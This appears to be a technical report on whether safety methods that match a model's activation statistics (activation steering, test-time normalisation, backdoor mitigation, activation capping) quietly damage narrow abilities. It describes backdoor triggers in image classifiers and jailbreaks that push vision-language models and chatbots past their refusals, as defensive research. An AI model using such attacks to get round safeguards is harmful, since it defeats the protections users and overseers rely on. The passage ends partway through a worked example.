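# Hidden capability loss when safety methods match a model's internal statistics at inference time

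## What is statistic matching, and what could it damage?

Statistic matching changes how a trained neural network behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It shifts and rescales the network's intermediate results so that their average, spread or range matches a reference computed from other inputs. Engineers use it to help image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures. Safety researchers use closely related techniques on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make their answers less toxic or more truthful.

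Both groups want to preserve the network's other abilities. Papers on language models usually support the claim that these abilities survive with one or two scores averaged over many questions or sentences, but an average can hold steady while performance on a small subset collapses.

### Activations and their statistics

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. This vector is often thousands of numbers long, and each position in it is called a channel.

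Over a thousand inputs, each channel takes a thousand values. The mean is their average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two channels measures whether they rise and fall together. If both channels have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in two sets of texts, but move together in one set and independently in the other, only their covariance differs between the sets.

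The basic operation works on one channel at a time:

x' = (s_ref / s_now)(x − m_now) + m_ref

Here x is an activation, m_now and s_now are the channel's current mean and standard deviation, and m_ref and s_ref are the reference statistics. If the channel has the values 3, 3, 7 and 7 on four inputs, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. Suppose the reference mean is 2 and the reference standard deviation is 1. For the value 7, subtracting 5 leaves 2, halving gives 1, and adding 2 gives 3. The four values become 1, 1, 3 and 3, which have the same mean and standard deviation as the reference.

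Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, give the same formula as the map that carries one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution onto another. For distributions of other shapes, it matches only the mean and the spread. If the two spreads are equal, the formula reduces to adding a constant, m_ref − m_now. Many methods of activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, add only a constant. In practice the spreads differ. Rodríguez and colleagues found different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. Their own method, Linear-AcT, fits a slightly different straight line to sorted samples. It treats every activation separately because a model can have millions of them and a joint map would be too hard to estimate.

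The formula itself erases no information, because anyone who knows the four statistics can reverse it. Any harm arises in the later layers, which still have the weights that training fitted to the old values and respond differently to a 3 than to a 7.

### Batch normalisation and layer normalisation

Similar arithmetic already sits inside many image networks. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, is a layer that centres and scales each channel by statistics computed over many inputs:

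y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers the network learns. After training, the layer normally uses running averages of μ and σ from the training set.

Those stored averages fit badly when the pictures change. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites the example of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose accuracy falls from 76.1% on the ImageNet test to 18% on corrupted versions of the pictures. Test-time adaptation tries to repair such a model during use, with only the new, unlabelled inputs. Its simplest form, test-time batch normalisation, replaces the stored μ and σ with values computed from the current batch of test images. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to two papers from 2020 and notes that it is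 related to an earlier technique called AdaBN.

Recomputing the statistics is a form of statistic matching, because after the swap every channel leaves the layer with mean β and standard deviation γ, as it did on the training images. Here β and γ serve as m_ref and s_ref. If a corruption multiplies a channel's values by a positive constant and adds another constant, normalizing with the new μ and σ removes both changes, and the layer's output is the same as for clean images. The drawback is that an image's result now depends on the other images in its batch, so a photograph of a cat produces different activations in a batch of cats than in a batch of lorries.

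Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, use layer normalisation instead. It computes the mean and standard deviation across the channels of a single token's vector, then uses them to centre and scale that vector. Many recent models use a simpler version that rescales without centring. A token with the activations 1, 3, 5 and 7 has mean 4 and standard deviation 2.24 whatever else the batch contains. A language model therefore has no stored population average to recompute.

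Layer normalisation controls the spread of values within one token's vector, but a single channel can still vary from text to text. For example, a channel can average 2 over polite sentences and 5 over abusive ones, and a safety method can measure and remove that difference. This requires a calibration set, the examples from which the method's designers estimate the statistics.

### Covariate shift and label shift

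A channel's mean can change for two reasons. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the mix of classes or tasks stays the same, as when a camera lens gets dirty. Under label shift, each kind of input looks the same, but some kinds become more or less common. For a language model, the "labels" are kinds of task, so label shift could be a change in the share of requests that concern chemistry or arrive in Welsh.

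Sreeram and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed, where X is the input and Y is the right answer. Early work on test-time batch normalisation also kept the mix of classes constant, which is the narrower sense of covariate shift described above. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed.

Real data often combine the two. Vianna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fatty liver on ultrasound images from seven devices, then tested it on images from another institution, which used a single device not among the seven. The new device and new patients changed how the images looked, and the share of images showing fatty liver fell from 84% in the training set to 69% in the test set.

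Both shifts can change the mean by the same amount, so the mean alone is not enough to distinguish them. Suppose a channel reads 10 on every picture of a cat and 0 on every picture of a dog, so that an even mix has mean 5. If brighter lighting adds 4 to every reading, the mean rises to 9, and subtracting 4 restores the original readings. If the lighting stays the same but 90% of the pictures now show cats, the mean also rises to 9. Subtracting 4 then moves every cat from 10 to 6, close to the midpoint where a classifier might set its threshold. Matching the standard deviation too puts the cats at 6.7, which is little better.

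Test-time batch normalisation assumes that changes in activations come mostly from unwanted covariate shift. If the mix of inputs has changed, the network's output should change too, but the correction removes part of the evidence of the new mix.

### Perplexity, MMLU and narrow capabilities

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts running text. The model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next, and the loss for that token is −ln p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over N tokens:

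perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at another has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the right one, at both positions.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an exam of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including college biology, formal logic and business ethics. The usual score is the share of all questions answered correctly, and random guessing scores about 25%.

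Researchers often use these two aggregate metrics together to check a steering method. Rodríguez and colleagues measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and overall MMLU accuracy. On Meta's Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT cut the rate of toxic output from 5.80% to 1.35%, while perplexity rose from 9.06 to 9.56 and MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. *GAPS* (2026), a more recent steering paper, also uses perplexity and MMLU, but it scores MMLU by the average probability of the correct option, which responds more smoothly to small losses than accuracy does.

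MMLU has since lost standing. Frontier models now routinely score above 90%, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) concludes that the exam no longer separates the leading systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. They studied 60 benchmarks, including MMLU, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Many models have probably also seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six frontier models for signs of memorisation and flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions. Some of the answer key is also wrong. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, use an error rate of about 6.5%.

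Saturation matters less when MMLU is used to check a safety method, because the check compares a model with its own unaltered version, and that model is often a small one that scores far below the ceiling. Gemma2-2B, for example, scores 53.1% before any change. MMLU can also detect broad damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three steering methods. At its working strength, the method that best preserved MMLU scores stayed within about three points of the unsteered model.

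Compressing 57 subjects into one number is a bigger problem. Paquin and Jain analysed the answers of 1,000 open models and estimated ability on science and mathematics questions separately from ability on the rest. The two correlate at 0.965, so the total is a fair summary for most ordinary models. Still, 11 of the 50 models with the best totals fall outside the top 50 on science and mathematics, though a shorter test would produce much of that reshuffling by chance. The study also covered models only as their makers released them. Editing a model's activations could damage one ability without the other, even if training improves both together.

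Equal scores can hide real differences between models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions to questions that the leading earlier models had all solved. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions, with about a fifth of the error of a forecast based on the saturated scores alone.

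A narrow capability is an ability that only a small share of inputs require, such as one subject, one language, one answer format or one kind of reasoning. An MMLU subject with a hundred questions makes up 0.7% of the exam. Much of what people use language models for is rarer than that in ordinary text.

### The question

Statistic matching applies a correction computed from a population to every input, including inputs whose statistics differ from the population's. In the earlier example, the channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the reference has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the channel's figures come from everyday English prose, and that on chess notation its value is already 2, the reference mean. The formula changes this value to 0.5, which is 1.5 reference standard deviations too low. Whether this hurts the model's chess depends on how later layers use the channel,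 so only a test can settle it. If chess makes up one token in ten thousand, neither the calibration set nor the average score afterwards is likely to reveal the change.

A direct test would match a language model's activations to a safe reference and confirm that aggregate metrics stay level. It would then compare the model's answers before and after matching, question by question, on abilities that are rare in the calibration set. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does all of this, although one may exist on a forum or inside a company.

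Among studies of interventions, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this report's question. They test 23 methods on two Gemma models, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, and score each method on 15 metrics because earlier evaluations covered side effects "only in fragments". But their steering targets are 500 concepts from a general list, and they measure knowledge with an MMLU score.

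The closest work on metrics concerns compression. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines models whose activations are rounded to four bits to save memory. Perplexity usually ranked the rounding methods correctly but understated the damage, which affected recall of rarely seen facts and retrieval of information from the prompt. In one small model, two versions with nearly the same perplexity differed by 0.11 in accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Rounding is a different operation from matching a mean, so the result shows a weakness of perplexity as a metric but provides little evidence about safety methods.

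Most of the remaining evidence comes from two fields that rarely overlap. Research on test-time adaptation studies matching directly, and measuring accuracy for each class can show which inputs it harms. However, this research mostly uses image classifiers, and Sreeram and colleagues observe that it tests mainly on covariate shift from corrupted images, the condition for which matching was designed. Research on activation steering deals with language models and often has a safety purpose, but most of its methods shift the mean without changing the spread. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers typically look for side effects only after steering, on a few hand-picked metrics.

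The two fields also get their statistics from different sources. An adapted image classifier usually computes them from the current batch, so a bad correction may disappear with the next batch. A steered language model typically uses statistics estimated in advance, so a correction that works badly for one kind of input will do so every time that kind of input appears.

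## How do safety methods match internal statistics?

Researchers have matched activations to disarm sabotaged image classifiers, to restore refusals in chatbots that accept pictures, and to reduce toxic text. The methods range from matching a histogram for every neuron to enforcing a lower limit on a single number per layer. Some alter every input, while others alter only those that look suspicious. How much a method matches and how often it acts both affect how much ability a model could lose without anyone noticing.

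### Undoing a backdoor in an image classifier

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a classifier during training. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and labels them all with one target class. The finished classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but assigns almost any picture with the trigger to the target class.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, found that a backdoor trigger changes the distribution of a poisoned network's activations. They ran pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, through a poisoned network with and without the trigger. In a neuron near the output, the two histograms of activations were clearly separated. In a network trained on clean data, the same trigger barely changed the activations. Their method, Batch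 Normalization Alteration (BNA), shifts the activations of triggered pictures back to the clean distribution without changing any trained weights.

Li and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with two equally common classes. The inputs of the classes follow Gaussian distributions with means −μ and +μ and variance σ² in every direction. The trigger moves inputs of the first class, the source class, to mean −μ + ε and variance σ_b². The classifier has one hidden layer, then batch normalisation, and no nonlinear step. Take a hidden unit with weights w, stored mean m and stored variance v. Triggered inputs regain the distribution of clean source-class inputs if the layer replaces m and v with:

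m* = (σ_b/σ)m + (σ_b/σ − 1)w·μ + w·ε

v* = (σ_b/σ)²v

(The paper prints the second formula without the square, though the first formula and the later proof both need it.)

The theorem describes partial correction, in which the layer uses a mean and standard deviation that lie a fraction α of the way from the corrected values to the stored ones. Correction is full at α = 0 and absent at α = 1. As α rises, the activations of triggered inputs diverge further from the clean ones, and the probability that a triggered input receives its true class falls steadily. This holds if the classifier errs on less than half of each class, the attack succeeds more than half the time, and the trigger does not increase the spread (σ_b ≤ σ). At α = 0, the probability equals the classifier's normal accuracy on the source class.

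The proof relies on the difference between the two output scores being Gaussian, which means the probability depends only on the mean of that difference divided by its standard deviation. This ratio is linear in α, and the three conditions make its slope negative. For example, say a score below 0 means the source class, clean source pictures score −2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises the average to +2. Without correction, about 2% of triggered pictures are classified correctly. Correcting halfway lowers the average to 0 and raises the share to 50%, and full correction lowers the average to −2 and raises the share to 98%.

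The theorem covers only triggered inputs. It gives no bound on the harm to clean inputs, which the same correction would move away from the values that later layers normally receive. It also measures divergence along one path, so it does not show that reducing the distance between two distributions always helps.

Real activations are rarely Gaussian, and a trigger can change the shape of their distribution as well as its mean and variance. BNA therefore allows each neuron a transformation that can also cut off extreme values:

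h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), ν)

Here z is the activation, μ and σ now denote a shift and a scale for that neuron, and ω and ν are upper and lower limits. To set these numbers, the defender needs the trigger, which the attacker has kept secret. A separate detection procedure therefore searches for the smallest change that flips clean pictures from one class to another. If an unusually small change is enough for some pair of classes, the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor and takes that change as an estimate of the trigger. The defender then adds it to clean pictures to create artificial triggered ones. An optimiser adjusts the transformation until the histograms of the two sets agree as closely as possible. The reference statistics come from clean pictures passed through the same poisoned network.

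The networks in the experiments already had batch normalisation, so Li and colleagues adjusted only its stored means and standard deviations. For CIFAR-10, they adjusted fewer than 10,000 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights in the network. The calibration set held 1,000 images.

BNA also limits when the correction applies. The original network classifies every picture, and only those it assigns to the suspected target class go through the corrected copy. If the copy gives a different class, that class replaces the first one.

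Against a small-patch trigger, BNA cut the attack's success rate from 95.7% to 1.4%. The share of triggered pictures classified correctly rose from 4.0% to 88.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.2% to 90.3%. Across the main CIFAR-10 attacks, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.9 points. The largest losses came from attacks in which every class was a target for some other class, so a picture could go through a corrected copy whatever the answer. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the loss was 6.9 points. Stopping the attack did not always restore the correct class. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, the attack's success rate fell to 1.6%, but only 34% of triggered pictures were classified correctly.

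The results also include a small case in which accuracy fell in one class while overall accuracy barely changed. The single-target attacks all used class 9 of CIFAR-10, trucks, as the target. With the patch trigger, the corrected copy replaced the original network's correct label with a wrong one on 13.9% of clean truck pictures. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Across the attacks, the corrected copies wrongly flagged between 6% and 20% of clean pictures from the target classes. Li and colleagues report these figures as false alarms of their trigger detector, but for someone who relied on the classifier to find trucks, they would be a loss of ability.

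They also tested repairs on a network that had no backdoor because it was trained on clean data. Five rival methods, all of which change the network's weights or remove neurons, lowered its accuracy by 18.8, 6.8, 3.4, 0.6 and 0.4 points. BNA has no figure in this comparison because its detection step found no backdoor, so the correction never started. Checking first is sensible, but it means that BNA's effect on accuracy after a false detection remains unmeasured.

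### Removing the shift that a picture causes

George Kesidis, who co-wrote the backdoor paper, later worked on a related method for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models usually join an image encoder to an existing language model. The language model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests in text, but it refuses less often when a request comes with a picture.

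Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured how adding a picture affects the safety of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of a set of harmful questions when each came with a harmless picture, and to 1.9% when there was no picture. With a blank picture the rate was 56.9%, so the picture's content cannot be the main cause. In a plot of the model's activations, inputs with and without a picture formed separate clusters.

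Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), moves the activations back towards the text-only cluster:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the activation for the question with its picture, h_text is the activation for the question alone, and h_blank is the activation for the question with a meaningless picture. The number α sets the strength. The difference in brackets estimates the effect of having any picture at all, so whatever this particular picture contributed should remain in h. (The paper later gives the correction with a minus sign, which would move the activations the wrong way.)

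CMRM has two versions. One computes the difference separately for each question. The other finds the main direction of the differences over a calibration set and applies it to every input, which takes much less computation. Both change the last token's activation at every layer.

The first version cut the rate of unsafe answers on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the second cut it to 5.4%. Liu and colleagues tested ability with ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, and LLaVA-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades free-form answers about pictures. ScienceQA accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.1% with the first version and 65.9% with the second. The LLaVA-Bench score fell from 79.2 to 77.3 and 78.7. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, each score changed by less than one point.

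The LLaVA-Bench result is weaker evidence for the version that needs less compute, because its calibration set included samples from LLaVA-Bench. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with only harmful questions in the calibration set. LLaVA-1.5-7B then did slightly better on both ability tests, while another model, ShareGPT4V, lost 2.2 points on ScienceQA. The strength of the correction, α, also affected the results. At α = 2, the correction moved activations past the text-only cluster and out of the language model's normal range, and the model's answers got worse.

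CMRM subtracts the whole estimated effect of adding a picture. Zou, Kang, Kesidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that only part of this shift is harmful. They trained a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe text requests by their activations, and its accuracy in the middle layers was about 90%. When they applied it to requests with pictures, it labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones, because the pictures had shifted their activations toward those of safe requests.

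That push was larger in successful attacks. Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the shift the picture caused and the direction from unsafe to safe text, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for those that did not.

Their method, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along this direction. It starts from a difference in means, s, the average activation on safe text requests minus the average on unsafe ones. For each new input, the model writes a caption of the picture. A second pass with the caption in place of the picture gives the activation x_caption, and the shift is m = x_image − x_caption. The corrected activation is:

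x' = x_image − ((m·s)/‖s‖²)s

The fraction measures how far m extends along s. Subtracting all of m would leave exactly x_caption, so the later layers would receive only what the caption mentions about the picture. Colours, textures and the arrangement of objects would often be lost. ShiftDC removes only the component of m along s, which leaves everything perpendicular to s unchanged.

After the correction, the activation has the same component along s as the captioned version of the request. ShiftDC matches only this one number, and it takes the reference value from the input itself instead of a population average, so it is less likely to force an unusual input towards a typical value. However, if the caption leaves out the detail that makes a picture dangerous, the corrected activation will reflect the omission.

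On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the success rate of attacks that write harmful text into the picture from 69.3% to 39.7% on the MM-SafetyBench benchmark and from 62.4% to 8.5% on the FigStep benchmark. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

Zou and colleagues tested ability on four models with MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, and MM-Vet, which requires open answers. On MM-Vet, three models' scores changed by 0.2 points or less, and Qwen-VL-7B's fell from 40.9 to 39.7. A rival defence that adds a warning to the prompt lowered the same model's score to 29.1. They also checked whether the models now treated harmless requests as harmful, and the rate rose by at most 1.6 points. They did not compare ShiftDC with CMRM. The geometry gives good reason to expect that removing one component of the shift reduces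 ability less than removing the whole shift, but the two papers used different ability tests.

### From a difference in means to a full transport map

ShiftDC uses a difference in means to find a direction. Activation steering of language models more often adds the difference itself, for example by adding the difference between the mean activations on toxic and harmless sentences to the model's activations as it processes new text. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen quantity, here the average squared distance that points move. It shows when adding the difference in means is the best choice.

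Suppose the source activations are Gaussian with mean m_s and covariance matrix S_s, and the target activations are Gaussian with mean m_t and covariance matrix S_t. The cheapest map is:

T(x) = m_t + A(x − m_s)

A = S_s^(−1/2)(S_s^(1/2) S_t S_s^(1/2))^(1/2) S_s^(−1/2)

S^(1/2) denotes the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself, and S^(−1/2) is its inverse. The map subtracts the old mean, reshapes the cloud of points with A and adds the new mean. The covariance after reshaping is A S_s A, which equals S_t. Other matrices that also rotate the cloud can produce S_t, but A moves the points least. With a single channel, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the map reduces to the one-channel formula for matching a mean and a spread.

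Now let both covariances equal the same matrix S. The expression in the inner brackets becomes S², its square root is S, and A becomes S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. The map reduces to:

T(x) = x + (m_t − m_s)

Difference-in-means steering adds the difference between the means of two sets of activations to a model's activations. This is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians if their covariances are equal, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that steering methods of this kind implicitly assume they are. When the covariances differ, adding the vector aligns the means of the two distributions but not their shapes.

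*Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the same vector without assuming Gaussian distributions. It considers affine maps (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) that stop a linear classifier from telling two groups of activations apart. The one that changes the activations least, in mean squared terms, adds the difference between the two means. This is compatible with the transport result because equal means are enough to defeat a linear classifier even if the covariances differ, whereas the transport map must reproduce the whole target distribution. A language model's later layers are not linear, so they can still respond to a difference in covariance that the added vector leaves in place.

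Matching the covariance as well changes inputs that a simple shift would leave alone. Take two channels that each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets of text, but are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.6 in the target. A method that treats each channel separately leaves them unchanged. The full map has a matrix A with 0.95 on the diagonal and 0.32 off it, so it moves an input at (1, 1) to (1.26, 1.26) and one at (1, −1) to (0.63, −0.63). If some rare ability depends on the difference between the two channels, the map weakens its signal by 37% without changing either channel's mean or variance.

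For a layer with 4,096 channels, the full map also requires covariance matrices with about 8.4 million distinct entries each, so practical methods for language models usually match one channel at a time.

### Transport maps against toxic text

Linear-AcT belongs to a framework called Activation Transport (AcT). Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier steering methods change each activation x to ωx + β, usually with ω set to 1. One of the exceptions, AURA, sets β to 0 and shrinks the activations of neurons that respond to toxic text.

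Linear-AcT estimates both numbers. It sorts a channel's activations on toxic sentences, sorts those on non-toxic sentences, pairs the two lists by rank and fits a line by least squares:

ω = Σãb̃ / Σã²

β = m_b − ωm_a

m_a and m_b are the two means, and ã and b̃ are the sorted toxic and non-toxic values minus their own means. The published formula has b̃² in the denominator, which does not minimise the squared error. If the toxic values are 1, 3 and 5 and the non-toxic ones are 2, 3 and 4, then ω is 0.5 and β is 1.5, and the map turns the toxic values into the non-toxic ones.

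Rodríguez and colleagues add two precautions to the formula. They fit the layers in order, because a correction in one layer changes what the next layer receives. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, they also leave an activation unchanged if it lies outside the range observed in the toxic samples. This protects some unusual inputs, but not unrelated texts whose activations fall within that range, as many do in most channels.

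On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT cut the toxicity rate from 4.17% to 0.56%, but overall MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3%, the largest loss among the five steering methods compared. Mean-AcT, a version that adds the difference in means and ignores the spread, reduced toxicity about as much, to 0.54%, and lowered MMLU to 51.6%. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.23, compared with 0.81 for Linear-AcT. On Llama3-8B, the two versions gave nearly identical results.

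Linear-AcT did slightly better than Mean-AcT on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On Gemma2-2B, it raised one multiple-choice accuracy score from 21.1% to 26.0%, while Mean-AcT raised it to 25.1%. On these averages, Linear-AcT lost as much as Mean-AcT or slightly more, which offers little support for the argument for matching the spread. That argument is that a constant shift can push activations outside the range seen in training and so damage the model's other abilities.

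The perplexity figures also need some caution, because the results table includes only settings with small increases. For each method in the toxicity comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the strength that reduced toxicity most among settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. This does not make the figures wrong, but it makes MMLU the more informative check.

A follow-up from largely the same team at Apple addresses another weakness. AcT fits each layer's map separately, with no regard for what the map does further on. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduced LinEAS, which trains the maps for all layers together. Each layer's map has the familiar form:

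T(z) = ω⊙z + b

The symbol ⊙ means each channel has its own multiplier. During training, the toxic sentences pass through the model with all the maps in place, and the non-toxic sentences pass through the unaltered model. For each channel in each chosen layer, the training procedure sorts both sets of activations and adds up the squared gaps between values of equal rank. It then adjusts all the multipliers and shifts together to reduce the total. An optional penalty pulls multipliers towards 1 and shifts towards 0, which leaves many channels unchanged.

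The reference statistics came from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The team tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On Gemma2-2B the toxicity rate fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, and on Qwen-7B from 3.9% to 1.9%. The team again checked ability with Wikipedia perplexity, which rose by at most 0.67, and overall MMLU accuracy, which fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

In the same experiments, perplexity and MMLU did reveal the damage done by one method. Applying Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means, at every layer cut DeepSeek-7B's toxicity rate to 0.07%, but perplexity rose above 1,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to 23.1%, slightly below random guessing. Toxicity fell because the model no longer produced coherent text.

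With the penalty, LinEAS matched only about 1% of the activations in Qwen-7B but reduced toxicity as much as the full version did, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. Most of the matching in the full version therefore contributed little to safety and somewhat reduced the model's ability.

### Capping a single direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limit the intervention in another way in *The Assistant Axis*. They start from the premise that a chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant but can drift into other characters during a conversation, some of them harmful. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each. They then subtracted the mean of these role-playing activations from the default assistant's mean activation, and they call this difference in means the Assistant Axis.

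A model's position on this axis partly predicts how it will behave. In two-turn conversations, the further a model's activations were from the assistant end in the first turn, the more harmful its answer in the second tended to be, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed the model about its own consciousness.

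Activation capping sets a minimum for the component along the axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the component of h along v, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the component becomes 5. If the component is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The formula leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, as ShiftDC does, but uses the same τ for every input.

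To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the component on 912,000 sampled responses, in which the models either played roles or answered as themselves. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The default assistant's average response is also near the 25th percentile. Many ordinary answers probably fall a little below that average, so the cap moves them as well as the rare extremes.

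Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped several neighbouring layers. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the caps on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that tell the model to adopt a harmful character, and the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. In replays of longer conversations, a capped Llama model recognised signs of suicidal distress, which the uncapped version had encouraged.

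Lu and colleagues used a broader set of ability tests than the toxicity papers did:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, with a sample of 1,400 questions
- GSM8k, school mathematics, with a sample of 1,000 problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that the cap might weaken such "soft skills". They report no loss of performance at the best settings, and some scores rose slightly.

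The way they chose those settings makes the result look somewhat better than it is. For each candidate, they added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks and compared the total with the reduction in harm, so a 5% loss in mathematics and a 5% gain in following instructions would sum to zero. They report the four scores separately for the chosen settings, but they chose those settings partly because they scored well on the same benchmarks.

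The four benchmarks also don't measure fiction writing or role-play, the abilities the cap seems most likely to affect. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant end, so the cap will often be active when someone asks for fiction or role-play. Lu and colleagues call the benchmark set limited, and they tested no frontier models or models trained for extended reasoning.

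### What each method matches and how its authors tested ability

| Method | What it matches | When it acts | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNA | Each neuron's histogram, by adjusting its mean and spread | After detecting a backdoor, on pictures assigned to a target class | Accuracy on clean pictures |
| CMRM | The text-only activation, by a shift | On every input with a picture | LLaVA-Bench, ScienceQA |
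| ShiftDC | One component, to its value for a captioned version of the input | On every input with a picture | MME, MM-Vet, false alarms on harmless requests |
| Mean-AcT | Each channel's mean | On every input, within the observed range | Perplexity, overall MMLU |
| Linear-AcT | Each channel's mean and approximate spread | On every input, within the observed range | Perplexity, overall MMLU |
| LinEAS | Each channel's sorted values, by a scale and a shift trained across layers | On every input | Perplexity, overall MMLU |
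| Activation capping | A minimum for one component in 8 or 16 layers | When the component falls below the threshold | IFEval, MMLU Pro, GSM8k, EQ-Bench |

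## What happens when the inputs are not the ones the statistics came from?

Every method in that table depends on statistics from a particular set of inputs, but users send different inputs in different proportions. The harm is easiest to calculate for label shift, where only the proportions of the classes change.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a classifier tells class A from class B by a single feature, x. Within each class, x is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is +2 for class A and −2 for class B. The classes are equally common in training, so the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 5. The variance within each class contributes 1, and the squared distance from each class mean to the overall mean contributes 4.

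The classifier answers A when x is above 0. It misclassifies an A only when x falls more than two standard deviations below the class mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. The error rate for B is the same, so accuracy is 97.7%.

In use, 90% of the inputs turn out to belong to class A, and nothing else changes. The unaltered classifier still scores 97.7%, because each class keeps its old error rate. But the overall mean is now 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and the overall variance is 1 + (4 − 1.6²) = 2.44. Matching restores the old mean of 0 and the old variance of 5:

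x' = √(5/2.44) (x − 1.6)

The classifier still cuts at x' = 0, which is x = 1.6 on the original scale. Matching the variance makes no difference, because rescaling cannot change the sign of x − 1.6. The boundary is now only 0.4 standard deviations below the mean of class A, so the error on that class rises from 2.3% to 34.5%. The error on class B falls to 0.02%, but B makes up a tenth of the inputs. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 65.5% + 0.1 × 99.98%, or 69.0%.

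If A makes up a share π of the inputs, the same steps give an error rate on A of Φ(−4(1 − π)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error rate is 11.5% at a 70/30 mix and 50% when every input is an A. This example follows one in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021), which used a seven-to-one mix.

Matching also moves the boundary the wrong way. When A is nine times as common as B, a good classifier should need less evidence to answer A. The best boundary is the point where the two classes are equally likely:

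0.9 exp(−(x − 2)²/2) = 0.1 exp(−(x + 2)²/2)

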